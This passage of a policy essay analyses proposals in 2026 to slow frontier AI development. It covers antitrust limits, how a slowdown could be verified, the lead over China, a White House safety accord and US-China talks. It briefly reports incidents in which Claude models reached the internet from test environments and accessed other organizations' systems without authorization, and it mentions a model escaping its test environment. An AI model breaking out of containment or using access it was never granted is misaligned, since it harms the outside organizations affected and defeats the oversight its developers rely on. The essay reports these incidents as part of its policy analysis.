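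Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR depends on the companies for access. Companies may also redact what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's autumn report. An evaluator who sees a breach but can't publish the evidence may not reassure a suspicious competitor.

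### The other developers' replies

Leaders of rival companies endorsed the essay within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through.

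None of the three posts specified how much to slow down, when to start or on what conditions. Berkowitz wanted to see whether the companies would agree on what "slow" and outside oversight meant, and then follow through. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) described a rare moment of agreement but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration.

The companies also had different stakes in an agreement to slow down. xAI was behind the three leaders, so it would gain if they slowed down and it did not. OpenAI was close to the front and had more to lose if it slowed down and its competitors did not.

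### Competition law

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they supply. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might find the agreement illegal whatever its purpose.

The first challenge came within a week, on September 18, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak if it relies only on public statements, because companies are allowed to share an opinion and each decide independently to slow down. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and private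 talks about release dates would give future plaintiffs better evidence.

The Associated Press also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since a company can test its models for longer or publish a way to detect deception without agreeing with others on the pace of development. A shared limit on that pace is the part of Amodei's plan that most needs legal protection.

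An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty, both real and perceived, discourages developers from working together on safety, and that policymakers could protect such work more clearly. According to the article, the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

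Companies would learn from guidance what regulators would tolerate, but customers could still sue them. A law that set the limit would solve more of the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other. The SAFE AI Act's possible limits on capability growth would work this way.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Lawfare quotes one market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and this could be verified. If every developer makes the same offer, each can wait indefinitely for the others to go first, as the firms in *Racing to Ruin* sometimes do. These offers are useful only if someone can confirm who has slowed down.

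Release dates are a poor test of whether a developer has slowed down, because developers use new models internally before they sell them. Direct measurements of capability are also too imprecise. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, had a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. A company that slowed from 2 times the old pace to 1.5 times would still be within that range, so an evaluator might not notice.

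A limit on the compute that goes into capability research would be easier to check, since the use of chips and electricity leaves records. But the evaluator would have to see how the whole company uses its compute. Someone watching only OpenAI's Astra models in August would have seen a sharp slowdown, although most of the computing capacity those models lost went to the company's other models. Companies could also disagree with evaluators about which research counts as safety work. Better methods would still let companies make progress with the same compute.

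Checking Chinese developers would be harder still. Tencent and DeepSeek have commissioned outside assessments, but these cover particular models, so they can't show how fast either company is developing its next one.

### How much delay the lead over China allows

Amodei accepts that fear of China limits the slowdown he wants. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" and create a serious security risk. David Sacks and other technology figures made the stronger claim that slowing down lets adversaries catch up.

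The size of the lead sets a limit on the total delay, not on the speed. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction f of their normal pace, while Chinese developers carry on at that normal pace. China draws level after

L ÷ (1 − f) months

With a six-month lead, the Americans could go at half speed for 12 months or at three-quarter speed for 24. Either way, they would end the period six months behind where they would have been at full speed, so a gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't add to the total delay.

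General tests put the American lead at roughly four to seven months, and Amodei wants an extra year or two. American developers could get that much time only if their lead grew or if China slowed down too. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic hoped that tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the time Amodei asks for. His calls for pacing and for tighter controls are therefore parts of one plan. The controls, the plan's second step, could also make China less willing to agree to anything, which might hinder the third step.

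The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace even if American companies slowed down. But they learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down too if better American models came out later, and American companies could then delay for somewhat longer than their lead without falling behind. Even if Chinese developers did keep their pace, fear of China would justify limiting a slowdown to a few months but not ruling one out.

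### Suspicion of the leaders' motives

Sacks also doubted that the companies were sincere. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means that companies obtain rules that suit them, often at the expense of smaller competitors.

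The timing gave him some grounds for suspicion. The essay appeared less than two months before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Chinese analysts interviewed by the Global Times instead saw Amodei's call as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

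Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation for years, even when critics accused it of hype or regulatory capture. That record is evidence against the claim that he invented his concern for the election. It is weaker evidence against the charge of capture, because a large company could want favourable rules for years. But his plan applies to frontier developers, so the burden would fall on Anthropic and its strongest competitors rather than on small companies trying to enter the market.

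Sacks's dare is also a poor test of sincerity. According to the race models, a developer that sincerely prefers a slower race may still keep going when its rivals do, so it could respond to the dare in the same way as a cynical one. A better test would be whether a company supports a binding limit that would cost it money, and keeps supporting it when the company is ahead.

### The White House accord

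The developers did reach an agreement later that month, but it was about controls and audits. On September 29 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

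Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
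| An independent committee of the board | Oversee the teams, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that problems get fixed |

Companies also promised to make sure that their models don't hack into outside systems. The promise followed a series of incidents, including four in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

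The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

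The accord covers part of the first step in Amodei's plan but omits the second step's limits on progress. Its outside auditor resembles an embedded evaluator but might visit only occasionally, whereas Amodei wants outsiders to have continuous access. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will also give them a reason not to be too strict. The board committee could be more useful than it looks, because a committee that hears directly from auditors would give employees' warnings another route. At OpenAI, employees' warnings about monitoring went to the executives responsible for release dates.

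Little has become public since then about the companies' regular meetings. The clearest follow-up has come from the government, whose Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline makes the voluntary promise more like a demand, and it suggests that at least some companies had not kept that promise two months after signing the accord.

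### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI just before the Washington summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). According to the Chinese account of the summit, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

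The summit produced two agreements on AI: a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Both governments confirmed them, which makes them the firmest results of the year. The White House also said the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence.

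Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, still nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These gaps matter because a developer may not know at first whether its model has escaped or merely malfunctioned, and without a clear rule, neither government will want to announce an embarrassing mistake by one of its own companies.

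On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying he also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. It is unclear whether officials held the round of talks planned for that month.

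In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology. Three days earlier, his government had announced the new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

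Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In one answer, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he applied the rule to "any military decisions", and in another to major military operations. A drone that chooses its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi wanted the countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control, but its account describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Until Beijing confirms the military commitment in similar words, it is best treated as an American account of the talks.

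### Why China has not taken up the slowdown

None of these agreements concerns the pace of development. Xi has called for shared rules and technical standards, most prominently at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. A country can support both while developing AI as fast as it can. China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate about slowing down by criticizing "fear-mongering". Berkowitz noticed no one in China who shared the American executives' urge to stop.

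China has a practical reason for this besides distrust. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead. Amodei's plan is also meant to protect that lead, partly by denying China chips. A Chinese official could share Amodei's worries about runaway AI and still see the offer as a bad deal. To interest Beijing, an American government would probably have to offer something in return, such as easier access to chips. But Bessent emphasized after the Shenzhen meeting that American developers must stay ahead.

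The incident channel could still help with a later agreement. The *trust dilemma* that Katzke and Futerman describe is easier to escape when each side has reliable information about the other. Prompt and honest warnings about accidents would show each government whether it can trust what the other says, though they would not reveal how fast anyone was developing AI.

### Sharing safety work at full speed

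Cooperation on safety doesn't require anyone to slow down, which makes it easier to agree on. Companies can report incidents to each other, agree on standard tests and share methods for keeping models under control. The accord's regular meetings are supposed to do some of this in the United States, and the exchange of testing methods Bessent described would do it between governments. Sharing also addresses the problem Trout identified, where each company leaves expensive safety research to the others.

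Developers have reasons to withhold even safety information. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help rivals go faster, and a good account of how a model escaped its test environment could reveal how the company trains it. A government that shares a test for dangerous cyber abilities may also show a rival government how to carry out an attack. Governments can more safely share general procedures, such as how to isolate a test environment, than the details of particular attacks.

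Sharing does not remove the incentive to race, and developers might respond to the lower risk by going faster, as they do in Gan's model. It would still be worth doing because some of the benefit remains, but it is a poor substitute for the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

### Whether anyone had slowed down by December

Public measurements show no slowdown across the industry. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index about two months after Amodei's essay, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it soon afterwards. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for time horizons was also slightly shorter than its previous one.

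OpenAI twice paused some of its training and shelved a model, which gives it the best claim to have slowed down. But it did so after problems with its own models, not under an agreement with rivals, and it was back at the frontier by mid-November.

This evidence can't rule out a slowdown that began in the autumn. Developers probably did much of the research behind the November models before September, so a change made after the essay might not appear in public test scores until 2027. A company might also have moved faster without its new precautions. METR could test for a slowdown by repeating its assessment of Anthropic with September as the dividing line, and assessing OpenAI and Google the same way. The companies could help by publishing the share of their compute that goes into capability research, which any agreement to slow down would have to reduce.
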